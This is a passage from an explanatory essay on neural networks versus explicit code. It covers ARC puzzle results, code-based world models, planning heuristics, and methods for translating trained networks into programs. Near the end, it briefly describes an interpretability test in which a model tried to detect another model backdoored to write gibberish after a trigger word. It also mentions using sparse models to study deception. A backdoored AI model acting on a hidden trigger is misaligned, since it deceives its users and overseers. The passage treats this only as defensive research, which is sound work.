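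All 174 defects had already become part of a project, so whoever checked those changes had missed them. *CR-Bench-v2* measures how often AI catches what people overlooked, which means these results don't show that people are better reviewers. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested whether eight models found the problems that human reviewers had pointed out, and none found more than 31% of them. People and AI models seem to notice different problems, which is a good reason to use both.

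Repeated reviews would help a lot if reviewers' mistakes were independent. Suppose a program of 100 million lines, the size Segerie and Gédéon estimate for a complete AI, starts with one defect per thousand lines, and each review finds a third of those that remain. One review would reduce the 100,000 defects to about 67,000, and ten would reduce them to about 1,700. But ten copies of the same model would tend to overlook the same defects, so later reviews would find much less than a third. Reviewers would also miss defects that appear only when distant parts of the program interact, unless they looked at those parts together. *CR-Bench-v2* left out such defects as far as possible by keeping only those a reviewer could infer from the code itself.

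## What happens when networks and code are tried on the same task?

Networks and code are hard to compare fairly because competing systems usually also differ in their training data, inputs and computing power. The most closely matched comparison so far uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019.

### Two networks, one of which writes programs

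An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically two to five. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new grid and must produce the matching output, with every cell correct. For example, the rule might turn the largest of several grey shapes red. Other puzzles involve counting, symmetry, or objects that fall and bounce. Almost every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers helps little.

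One way to solve a puzzle is to write the rule as a program and run it on the new grid, which researchers call induction. For the puzzle with the grey shapes, the program might be:

```
def transform(grid):
    shapes  = find_shapes(grid)
    largest = max(shapes, key=size)
    return recolour(grid, largest, "red")
```

The other way, transduction, predicts the answer directly from the examples without stating a rule. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, trained one network for each way. Both networks started as the same small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained on the same puzzles. The first learned to write a Python program for each puzzle, and the second to write the answer grid.

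People wrote solutions to 100 puzzles, along with programs that generate new input grids. Other language models then varied and recombined these to make 100,000 new puzzles. The network and code approaches both trained on the same puzzles, though these may have favoured code because each had a Python solution.

The two networks used different amounts of computation at test time. The first network wrote 2,048 programs for each puzzle. The system ran them all on the example pairs, discarded any that got an example wrong, and chose at random among the rest. The second network searched for the grid it considered most likely. It couldn't check its answer in the same way, because it had no rule to try on the examples.

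Li and colleagues tested both on 400 new puzzles, with two tries at each. They also tested a combined system, which used the direct answer only when no program fitted the examples. They ran the comparison twice, with descriptions of the training puzzles from a weaker and a stronger language model:

| Source of puzzle descriptions | Network that writes programs | Network that writes answers | Combined |
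|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 11.1% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4 | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% |

Better descriptions helped the program writer much more, enough to move it ahead of the other network. But the two solved largely different puzzles in any case. With the GPT-4 descriptions, their separate scores add up to 34%, while the combined system solved 26.5%. They can therefore both have solved only about 7.5% of the puzzles, less than half of either network's score.

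Li and colleagues trained many networks of each type to check whether two networks might solve different puzzles just because they started from different random weights. Networks tended to solve the same puzzles as others of their own type, but not the same ones as networks of a different type.

On a second set of puzzles, which tests one concept at a time, programs did better at counting, while direct answers did better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. Direct answers also did well on this set as a whole. Li and colleagues suggest this is because a program's main advantage is combining several concepts, which these puzzles don't require.

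In theory, the two types should not differ so much, because a large enough transformer can approximate any of these rules. With unlimited training data, both networks should reach the same answers. The difference seems to lie in what each method learns easily from limited data, and it might shrink with more data. An earlier comparison on simpler tasks, from 2017, found that writing programs worked better overall.

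Li and colleagues then built a larger version, with up to 400,000 training puzzles and 20,000 programs for each test puzzle. The program writer scored 38%, the direct network 43%, and the two together 56.75%, close to the average person's 60.2% but far below the best person's 97.8%. These scores are less useful for comparing the two approaches, because the direct network had 100,000 extra training examples and trained briefly on each test puzzle's own examples before answering. Writing code was competitive only when the system could try many programs. In a version that used less compute and wrote only a few hundred programs per puzzle, the program writer scored 14%, compared with 32% for direct answers.

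About 9% of the programs that fitted every example still gave the wrong answer for the new grid. For example, if the task was to recolour the largest shape, and that shape was also the leftmost one in every example, a program that recoloured the leftmost shape would pass the check. A person reading the code might notice the ambiguity, but the study scored only the answers and didn't test whether people could follow the programs. The network that wrote the programs was as opaque as the other network.

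Both types of network did better than people on the 20% of puzzles that people found hardest, and worse on the 20% that people found easiest. Li and colleagues infer that some rules are simple in Python but very hard for people to see. So a short program may be easy to read line by line but still express an idea that doesn't come naturally to its reader.

### Abstraction by distance and abstraction by program

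Chollet distinguishes two kinds of abstraction that closely match these results. One is comparing a new case with stored prototypes by a measure of distance, as when someone recognises a face. The other is treating cases as alike when the same series of operations applies to them, however different they look. A grid with three red squares and a grid with three blue crosses may share no coloured cells, but a program that counts shapes returns 3 for both.

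The first kind is similarity-based computation, and the second is what explicit code does well. However, the distinction is between ways of abstracting, not between networks and code. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, one network had to pick out promising programs from an enormous number of possibilities, which depends on recognising the kind of puzzle. The network that answered directly had learned from puzzles whose rules were all programs.

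Chollet concluded that AI needs both neural networks and explicit code. Knoop and Chollet argued in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (2024) that deep learning alone would not be enough to win the ARC Prize, an annual competition on these puzzles. That year's results were consistent with this. According to the competition's technical report, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the best entries that used only programs or only direct answers scored around 40%, and every top entry combined the two.

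The competition then moved to a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. The best entry of 2025 solved 24% of the set's private puzzles (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). By December 2026, four teams had passed 85%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. The organisers are now developing a test of whether AI can invent new ideas.

Many of the strongest systems have a language model write and test code. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes one by the company Poetiq that writes a program for each puzzle, runs it, repairs any errors, and combines several independent attempts. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of a model write and test programs separately, then another step inspects their solutions and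 revises the answers. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices rather than any single component, so the score can't show how much using code helped.

In all these systems a network writes the code. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tried to do without one. Their program, AlexNot, uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies candidate programs and keeps the better ones, preferring short programs that explain the examples. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that had won in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. Faisal reports that a network with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Search without a network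 works and is cheap, but by late 2026 it was far behind neural systems.

### Writing down the rules of a game

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of colours and a list of permitted actions, but not the rules or the goal. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as people who are new to the game.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write each game's rules as a program. Their system, Schema, checks the program's predictions against all earlier events in the game, revises the program when it is wrong, and uses it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% by itself and 95.35% with Schema. Both results used the same model weights, but Schema replayed any game with a score below 80 at a higher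 reasoning setting and kept the better result. Schema also gave the model an organised way to remember and test what it had seen, which might have helped even without code.

Later results make that explanation more plausible. Faisal reports that another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the competition's standard software and 100% with software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. So code, though a good way to keep track of a game's rules, may not have been the only one.

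### Many small programs with learned weights

A world model written as code is a program that predicts what a game will do next. Learning one is difficult mainly because a single large program is hard to find and repair. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang et al., 2025) instead uses hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity. One might encode the rule that pressing left on a platform moves the player left at speed 2, and another the rule that touching a skull kills the player.

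A language model writes these programs after looking at short stretches of play. Each program makes a definite prediction, which the system turns into probabilities by adding some uncertainty. It then multiplies the predictions together:

P(outcome) ∝ P₁(outcome)^θ₁ × P₂(outcome)^θ₂ × …

The sign ∝ means that the system rescales the results to add up to 1. Each θ is a learned weight that sets how much a program counts. Suppose that a player presses left while standing against a wall, and that two programs disagree about what happens:

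| Outcome | "Left" program, θ = 1 | "Wall" program, θ = 2 | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves left | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 | 11% |
| Stays still | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 | 88% |
| Moves right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001 | 1% |

A program that doesn't apply to the situation gives every outcome the same probability, so it has no effect on the result. Gradient descent could find the weights, but PoE-World uses a related method that suits small amounts of data. It then deletes programs whose weights are too low. Only the weights have to change gradually, not the programs. That partly avoids the problem with the spam program's `link_count > 3`, where small changes to the threshold usually had no effect.

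Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. It learned from less than a minute of demonstrated play, then practised for up to 3,000 steps. To test whether its learning would transfer, the researchers also changed the games, giving Pong three balls and three opponents and Montezuma's Revenge a new map. They compared PoE-World with WorldCoder, which also uses a language model but writes one program for the whole game, and PPO, a standard method that uses rewards to train a network to choose actions.

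| System | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

In Pong, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and a game ends when one side reaches 21 points. In Montezuma's Revenge, reaching a key earns 100 points. PoE-World learned far more than the network from a little experience, but with enough practice the network became much better than PoE-World at Pong. When the game changed, the network lost much of that advantage, while PoE-World's score stayed nearly the same.

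This comparison is much less even than the one on ARC because PoE-World had a demonstration and a separate planner, while PPO learned to act without a world model. To compare code with neural networks directly, the experiment would have needed to give a neural world model the same demonstration and planner, but it didn't include one. Piriyakulkij and colleagues mention that Diamond, a neural world model, still predicted players walking through walls after training on almost 100 hours of play.

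PoE-World and WorldCoder both use code, so using code can't explain PoE-World's advantage. Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out that dividing knowledge into parts is a separate choice from writing it as code, because networks can have parts too. WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines and let the player fly around the map, while PoE-World's had more than 4,000 lines and described platforms and ladders accurately.

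Even so, PoE-World predicted the whole next scene correctly for only 31% of randomly chosen frames of Montezuma's Revenge. It was still useful for planning, partly because it learned strict rules that excluded physically impossible scenes. Planning succeeded in five of nine attempts with those rules and in two without them, although the rules hardly changed the accuracy of its predictions.

Unlike the flower recogniser described earlier, PoE-World relied on other software for perception. An object detector, which the researchers had to adjust by hand for each game, supplied a list of objects with their positions and speeds. In their presentation of the work, Piriyakulkij and colleagues concede that "not everything is nice objects" and call for more flexible systems that also use networks.

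Piriyakulkij and colleagues measured play and prediction, not how well people understood the resulting model, so we also can't conclude much about readability from their results. Each small program is easy to follow, but the model's prediction depends on how hundreds of them combine. Reading the model's code for Montezuma's Revenge, a single game from the 1980s, would take 20 hours at 200 lines an hour.

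### Learning the rules in one life

PoE-World needed a demonstration of how the game worked. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) presents OneLife, a system that works without one. OneLife explores a survival game by itself, with no goals or rewards, and has to work out the rules from a single run. The game is a version of Crafter, in which players gather materials, make tools and fight zombies, and many events depend on chance.

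OneLife's model consists of laws, each with a condition and an effect. In simplified form, a law might look like this:

```
law zombie_chases_player:
    applies if   a zombie is near the player
    predicts     the zombie will probably move towards the player
```

The system combines the laws by the same kind of weighted multiplication as PoE-World, but leaves out any law whose condition isn't met. When a prediction is wrong, the system adjusts only the weights of the laws that contributed to it. If the player moves right while a zombie moves left, for example, the weight of a law about the player's belongings stays the same.

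In OneLife, a language model writes many small laws about whatever changed. It would split a fight with a zombie into separate laws for the player's health and the zombie's movement. Khan and colleagues explain that PoE-World instead relied on a large set of hand-designed program writers, each for a particular type of interaction. A language model also controls OneLife's exploration, because a player acting at random would die before seeing much of the game.

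Khan and colleagues tested each model by checking how highly it ranked the true next state of the game among false ones. OneLife did better than PoE-World in 16 of 23 scenarios. It also correctly identified the better strategies by simulating them.

Both systems in that comparison write code, so it shows progress in learning such models but not an advantage over networks. Published results for neural agents in the original Crafter can't settle the question either, because those agents usually see images instead of a list of objects, practise for around a million steps, and are scored on what they achieve rather than what they predict.

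The game also favours code because its true rules are a program, and because Khan and colleagues rebuilt it so that a structured text description contained everything needed to calculate the next state. Outside games, the true rules may not be a program, and a description of the state may be incomplete. Khan and colleagues describe world models in code as interpretable, editable and verifiable, but their two measures, of ranking and of simulated states, test only how well a model predicts.

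### Programs that guide a search or choose actions

Planning is a more natural task for code, because people have already written the rules down. In classical planning, a program receives a starting state, a goal, and a list of actions with exact conditions and effects. It searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. There are usually far too many sequences to try them all, so the program uses a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far each state is from the goal. In a block-stacking puzzle, a simple heuristic is the number of blocks in the wrong place.

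Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had language models write heuristics in Python. For each type of problem, they had a model write several and kept the one that worked best on a set of training problems. These heuristics solved many more new problems than the best general-purpose ones, and about as many as the strongest method that learned its heuristics from examples. They did this in a slow Python planner, while the competing methods used highly optimised C++.

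Because the planner checks the conditions of every action, a poor heuristic can make the search slower but can't produce an invalid plan. People can therefore trust the plan without understanding the heuristic. However, the experiment is an indirect test of networks against code, because the strongest learned competitor used an older statistical method instead of a deep network, and the study measured how many problems each heuristic solved, not whether people could read it.

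A program can also choose actions directly, without searching. Researchers call any rule for choosing actions a policy. This one would guide a robot along the right-hand wall of a maze:

```
if not wall_on_right:  turn right, then move forward
elif not wall_ahead:   move forward
else:                  turn left
```

None of these lines depends on the size of the maze, so the policy works equally well in a maze much larger than its author had in mind. Khan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which policies written as programs handled new situations better than neural ones did.

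A 2025 position paper by Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, questions what caused that difference. It re-examines the experiments in four earlier papers and finds that neural policies could handle the new situations as well as programs after simple changes to their training. One change was to use a smaller network and give it the same few inputs as the program. The maze program uses only two facts about nearby walls, whereas a network given the whole map can learn to rely on details found only in the mazes it trained on. Another change was to the reward. In a driving task, for example, this led the network to drive more slowly, which helped it cope with unfamiliar tracks.

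So in those experiments, the programs' advantage came largely from what the researchers let each policy see and what they rewarded. The paper doesn't conclude that networks and programs are equivalent, and argues that researchers should test both on tasks that need features of ordinary programs, such as a stack, a list from which a program always removes the newest item. A robot exploring a maze could use a stack to remember any number of junctions it had passed and return to them in reverse order.

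## Can a trained network be translated into code?

In most of these experiments, people or language models wrote the code. Another way to get explicit code is to train a network and then translate what it has learned.

A reader of 1a3orn's essay on matrices argued for explicit code from an assumption of interpretability research, that people can turn a network into a more abstract description they can follow. If such a description exists, the reader said, someone could in principle write it directly and skip the network. 1a3orn replied that a program can exist without anyone being able to find it. Training a network may be the only practical way to discover it, even if people can translate the result afterwards.

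### Every ReLU network is also a decision tree

1a3orn's example was the decision tree. A node with ReLU either outputs zero or passes on its total unchanged. Once we know which nodes do which, the rest of the network is only multiplication and addition, and it simplifies to one formula. For example, the two-node network for "exclusive or" described earlier is equivalent to this tree:

```
if a + b <= 0:     output = 0
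elif a + b <= 1:   output = a + b
else:              output = 2 - a - b
```

Some neural networks can be translated into decision trees that give exactly the same outputs, as Aytekin showed in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022). *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has such a tree. A tree could only approximate a transformer, because attention uses softmax, which is curved rather than piecewise linear.

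The trees quickly become enormous, because each extra node can double the number of branches. A network with five intermediate nodes can need 32 branches, and the spam network, with 100, could need 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Each question in that tree would also involve a weighted total of all 10,000 words, whereas the questions in the pneumonia project's tree were about simple facts, such as whether a patient had asthma. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) developed a faster conversion method in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, but it still has trouble scaling to images. They accept that people may not understand the trees, and instead use them to calculate how much each input affected a result.

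Some methods learn decision trees directly from data, but 1a3orn expected that, for many useful networks, finding a matching tree this way would take longer than the remaining life of the sun. The reader answered that interpretability researchers want the algorithm the network actually uses, not just a tree with the same outputs, and that gradient descent finds this algorithm within one training run, so it can't be impossibly hard to find. However, gradient descent makes small improvements to a network that already partly works. Code rarely allows such gradual progress, as the threshold in the spam program showed, so the difficulty of training is a poor guide to the difficulty of finding the same algorithm as code.

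Another reader pointed to chess, where programmers wrote fairly successful rules for judging positions before networks replaced them. This is reasonable evidence that people can make a lot of progress without a network, though chess experts could already explain much of how they judged a position.

### Clock arithmetic with sines and cosines

The small network that Mayer mentioned, which does clock arithmetic by a roundabout method, is one of the most completely translated so far. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers on a clock with 113 hours. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 gives 2. With 113 hours, one line of Python does the job:

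```
answer = (a + b) % 113
```

The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised these first, and only much later began to get nearly all the others right.

By then, it was treating numbers as angles. Its embedding turned each number a into the sine and cosine of wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Its later layers combined these to get the angle of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

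sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Going all the way round the circle leads back to the start, so the network never had to subtract 113. To read off the answer, it gave each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is 1 when c is correct and lower otherwise. The right-hand side is the dot product of the vectors for a + b and c, so the network finds an exact answer by measuring similarity.

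One value of k isn't enough, because two wrong answers always score 0.998. The network added up the scores from five values of k, or frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network to match it and measuring the effect on the network's error, which was tiny to begin with:

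| Change to the network | Effect on its error |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of its 512 intermediate nodes with simple formulas | Rises 3% |
| Replace its final scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines | Falls about 80% |
| Remove everything from the scores except the five frequencies | Falls 70% |
| Remove any one of the five frequencies | Rises sharply |

The account even works better than the network, because it omits the noise left in the network. Few programmers would think of adding numbers this way, but the method is exact and suits a system built from multiplication and addition.

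The Python line and the sines and cosines are both correct translations. The Python line is a better replacement for the network, while the trigonometry explains how the network gets its answers. Networks can also reach the same answers by different methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce different circuits (groups of connected nodes that do one job) for this task. But the trigonometric method isn't limited to one network design, since *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in a network that generates images.

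Multiplication on the same kind of clock seemed much messier, because researchers found all the frequencies instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analysis, which used frequencies suited to addition. Frequencies suited to multiplication showed that the network adds exponents. On a seven-hour clock, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³ (27 is 6 more than a multiple of 7), so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 12 − 7 = 5. A network can therefore look unreadable just because researchers have described it in the wrong variables.

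### Compiling programs into networks

Translating code into a network is easier to study than the reverse. RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a small programming language for describing what transformers compute. One of its operations selects which positions in the text to look at, another combines the values found there, and others change the value at each position separately. A tool called Tracr, released in 2023, compiles RASP programs into transformer weights, so researchers can test an interpretability method on a network whose algorithm they already know.

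Language models can now compile programs into weights themselves. Researchers at MIT reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write all 20,486 weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, in one reply and without running any code. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), then had Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 separately translate such a network into Python. The models could analyse the weights but not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

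The translation worked so well because Astra had designed the network as a program. Only 815 of its weights were nonzero, whereas almost all the weights are nonzero in a network trained on the game. Most of the nodes that Astra used acted as on/off switches. Two tracked the ball's direction, and four predicted where it would land.

Astra did much worse when it had no program to compile. Its networks recognised handwritten digits correctly about 50% of the time, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same design. Comparing each picture with the average of real examples of each digit gave 82%, so Astra's networks captured only roughly what digits look like. Goworek and colleagues tested only this one perceptual task.

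### Extracting Python from small networks

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a method that automatically turns a trained network into Python. MIPS looks for the smallest recurrent network that does a task perfectly, then records the network's internal state at each step. If the states form tight clusters, MIPS treats each cluster as a set of whole numbers or of 0s and 1s. It then searches for the shortest formulas that lead from one state to the next.

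A network that added binary numbers had four clusters, which represented two values: the current digit of the answer and the carry. With clearer names, the main part of the extracted program is:

```
digit = carry ^ c ^ d
carry = carry + c + d > 1
```

Here c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, and `^` means "exclusive or". This is the standard way to add binary numbers, and the network learned it from examples alone. Michaud and colleagues then used a proof tool to show that the program works for any two binary numbers, which testing could not establish.

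MIPS solved 32 of 62 such tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that wrote programs from examples, solved 30 but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. MIPS often failed when a network's states were too noisy or when the network stored information as fractions. Michaud and colleagues had left out any task that the networks couldn't learn perfectly.

Extracted code can be correct but very hard to read. For the task of adding the last five numbers in a list, MIPS produced the program on the left when it skipped the step that tidies up the network, and the one on the right when it included that step. Three lines of each are enough to show the difference:

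```
next_b = b - c - d - e + x + 480       next_b = a
next_d = -b + e - x + 472              next_c = b
y      = -d + 483                      y      = a + b + c + d + e
```

The program on the right keeps the last five numbers and adds them up. The other does the same job but stores the numbers in scrambled combinations. So some of the difficulty of reading a system comes from the form in which training happens to store information, and not only from the system's subject, as 1a3orn's essay suggests. Translation can remove the difficulty that comes from the form.

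### Decompiling transformers

A newer method works on transformers. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) proved that a certain kind of transformer can be rewritten exactly as a program in a version of RASP, provided that one of its operations can be simplified without changing the results. Like the decision trees, the exact program can be enormous. A four-layer network that found the most frequent letter in a string became 16,201,616 lines of code. Huang and colleagues then removed everything that made little difference to the output, leaving three lines that essentially count the letters and choose the one with the highest count.

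The researchers considered a decompilation successful if the short program gave the same answer as the network on at least 90% of inputs. Decompilation succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks on which networks could handle longer inputs than they had trained on, and for 9 of 14 simple formal languages. It failed for the three algorithmic tasks and three languages on which networks couldn't handle longer inputs. Huang and colleagues conclude that those networks had probably not learned a short algorithm, so there was none to extract. The method can also fail when a short algorithm exists.

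Others change the network to make extraction easier. *Weights to Code* (2026) presents the Discrete Transformer, whose parts are designed for conversion into Python.

### Training networks that are easier to read

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the network itself more readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was left. This sparsity limits how widely the network can spread a concept across its nodes, which discourages superposition.

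The researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. In one task, the model must close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One node detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first node to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

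*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that even single weights in weight-sparse transformers can often be explained, which is much less common in ordinary transformers.

However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and each of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues studied in detail took about a day of human work. They therefore don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable AI systems. They have begun training sparse models to mirror the activations of ordinary ones. In an early test, they changed the quotation-mark node in a sparse model and carried the change over to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark.

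### Testing a translation

A description of a network can sound convincing and still be wrong, so researchers test whether the network behaves as the description predicts. Gao and colleagues froze every node outside a circuit at its average value, and the model could still do the task, which showed that the circuit was sufficient. Performance was much worse when they disabled only the circuit, so it was also necessary.

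They acknowledge that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test that swaps in activations from other inputs that are equivalent according to the description. For example, if a circuit responds only to the type of quotation mark, activations from any other text with the same type of mark should work equally well.

A good translation should also predict mistakes. To decide whether to close a list with one square bracket or two, a sparse model used something like this:

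```
depth  = open_brackets / tokens_so_far
nested = depth > threshold
```

The model measured nesting depth by averaging open brackets over the tokens, rather than counting them as a programmer would. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give a depth of 0.2, but two in 100 tokens give 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 for one bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for an unnested one, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Someone who had seen the circuit succeed on short lists and translated it as "counts brackets" would have missed this error.

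The strength of a test also depends on how many of the possible inputs it covers. Nanda and colleagues could check every pair of numbers, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. If a program meets Huang and colleagues' 90% standard, that is good evidence that it captures the network's main method. But the standard would be far too low for replacing the network with the program in a job where mistakes do serious harm.

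### How much of a large model can people translate?

So far, people have translated only fragments of large language models. For example, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, but they explained only how it handled individual prompts.

Some of the fragments do look like parts of a program. Huang and colleagues extracted a program that copies a string by finding where the current token appeared before and repeating whatever came next. Large language models contain attention heads that do the same thing. In another example, a capable model told that Anna believes a red cup is blue can answer questions about both her belief and the real colour. *Reading Made-Up Minds* found a small set of directions that selects which of the two a question is about. Changing these directions switched the answer between belief and reality without altering the stored colours, and this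 worked in several families of models.

Language models might speed up this work, but they are still poor at interpreting trained networks. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on games they had designed and showed Astra only the weights. For a game of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found all nine holes but reported that the player caught moles by stepping on them, when the player actually used the action that normally means "do nothing" to whack them. In another test, Astra had to pick which of two small language models had been trained to write gibberish after a trigger word. It was right in all ten attempts when the gibberish examples had been present throughout training, but it never identified the trigger or the behaviour.

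Researchers disagree about whether a complete translation is possible. The reader who began the argument with 1a3orn thinks a network's weights are essentially a program in an unfamiliar language, so the task is to recover its structure. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training data is so varied, but suggest it may contain short programs for particular tasks. Gao and colleagues hope small and large models share many circuits, but acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

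Almost all the successes so far in translating networks into code involve tasks that people already knew how to program, such as adding, sorting and matching brackets, so they can't settle the question. They show that training can discover a short program where one exists, but not that one exists for recognising a face or judging whether an argument is persuasive.

Gao and colleagues suggest a partial translation, in which researchers would train a sparse model to mirror a large one only on a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. This would leave most of the large model unexplained, but it could provide evidence about the behaviour that matters most for safety.

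## How can networks and code share the work?

Developers can build a hybrid system, in which a network does some steps and explicit code does others. This gives them some of the benefits of both without having to translate a network into code. The philosopher Nicholas Shea offers a useful way to decide which steps to give to each.

### Steps that depend on content and steps that don't

In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (2021), Shea calls a step content-specific if it gives good answers only because of what its particular inputs and outputs represent. For example, an image network that labels certain pixel patterns "train" is usually right because those patterns tend to come from pictures of trains, so that step doesn't help it label cherries.

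A non-content-specific step works the same way on any content. "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" imply that Socrates is mortal. The same step leads from "All meerkats are skittish" and "Oleg is a meerkat" to "Oleg is skittish".

Code and networks can both contain content-specific and general steps. In the spam program, the test for "prize" is content-specific because it works only while real spam mentions prizes, but `and` and `or` are general because they combine any true-or-false values. In networks, the attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and repeat whatever came next are general because they do this for almost any token. Shea expects trained networks to rely mostly on content-specific steps, but accepts that they can learn general ones.

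Content-specific steps take a lot of training but run quickly afterwards. They are also hard to extend. Knowing the right response to one kind of input helps little in finding the right response to another, so the weights have to fit thousands of separate cases, and training on something new can erase what the network learned before.

They also do badly when the right action depends on events from long ago. Suppose an animal's best route today depends on whether it saw ripe fruit somewhere several days ago. If it makes one of ten possible observations on each of 12 days, there are a trillion possible histories. A system without a separate memory must be set up in advance to handle each one, while a system that can store observations needs only 12 entries. Shea takes this argument from the cognitive scientists Charles Gallistel and Adam King, but notes that transformers have handled long inputs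 better than it suggests.

General steps apply to new content immediately, but deciding where to apply them can take a huge amount of computation. A system with a million stored facts could try to draw a conclusion from any of about 500 billion pairs.

Combining networks and code can reduce the drawbacks of each. Shea's main example is a type of game-playing system that stores every screen it has seen and the reward that followed. For a new screen, it averages the rewards from similar ones, giving more weight to closer matches. If two stored screens have similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 to the new one, and led to rewards of 10 and 4, the estimate is (0.9×10 + 0.6×4)/1.5 = 7.6. A network learns which screens count as similar, which depends on the game. The averaging works the same way in any game, and the system can use a new memory after a single experience. But each decision takes longer as the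 system stores more screens.

Here the general step itself compares similarity, so Shea's distinction differs from the one between similarity and exact steps. Shea's is more useful for dividing up work because it separates what a system has to learn about its subject from what a programmer can write once.

There are at least three ways to divide the work:

| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | What people can inspect |
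|---|---|---|---|
| Code runs the procedure and a network judges | A chess position | A move | The search and every score, but not the reasons for a score |
| A network writes code and a computer runs it | A question in ordinary language | A program and its result | The program, but not how the network arrived at it |
| A network proposes and code checks | A formal statement | A proof that passes the check | The statement, the proof and the checker, but not how the network found the proof |

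### Code that searches and a network that judges

Stockfish, a free chess engine, chooses its moves with alpha-beta search. Suppose it is playing White and considering two moves. After the first, Black's best reply leaves the game level. The engine then finds a reply to the second that wins White's queen for nothing. It can reject the second move without looking at Black's other replies, because this one already makes the move worse than the first.

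With about 35 legal moves in a typical chess position, looking four moves ahead for each side would involve about 2 trillion positions without these shortcuts. Alpha-beta search needs only about 3 million if the engine happens to examine the best moves first.

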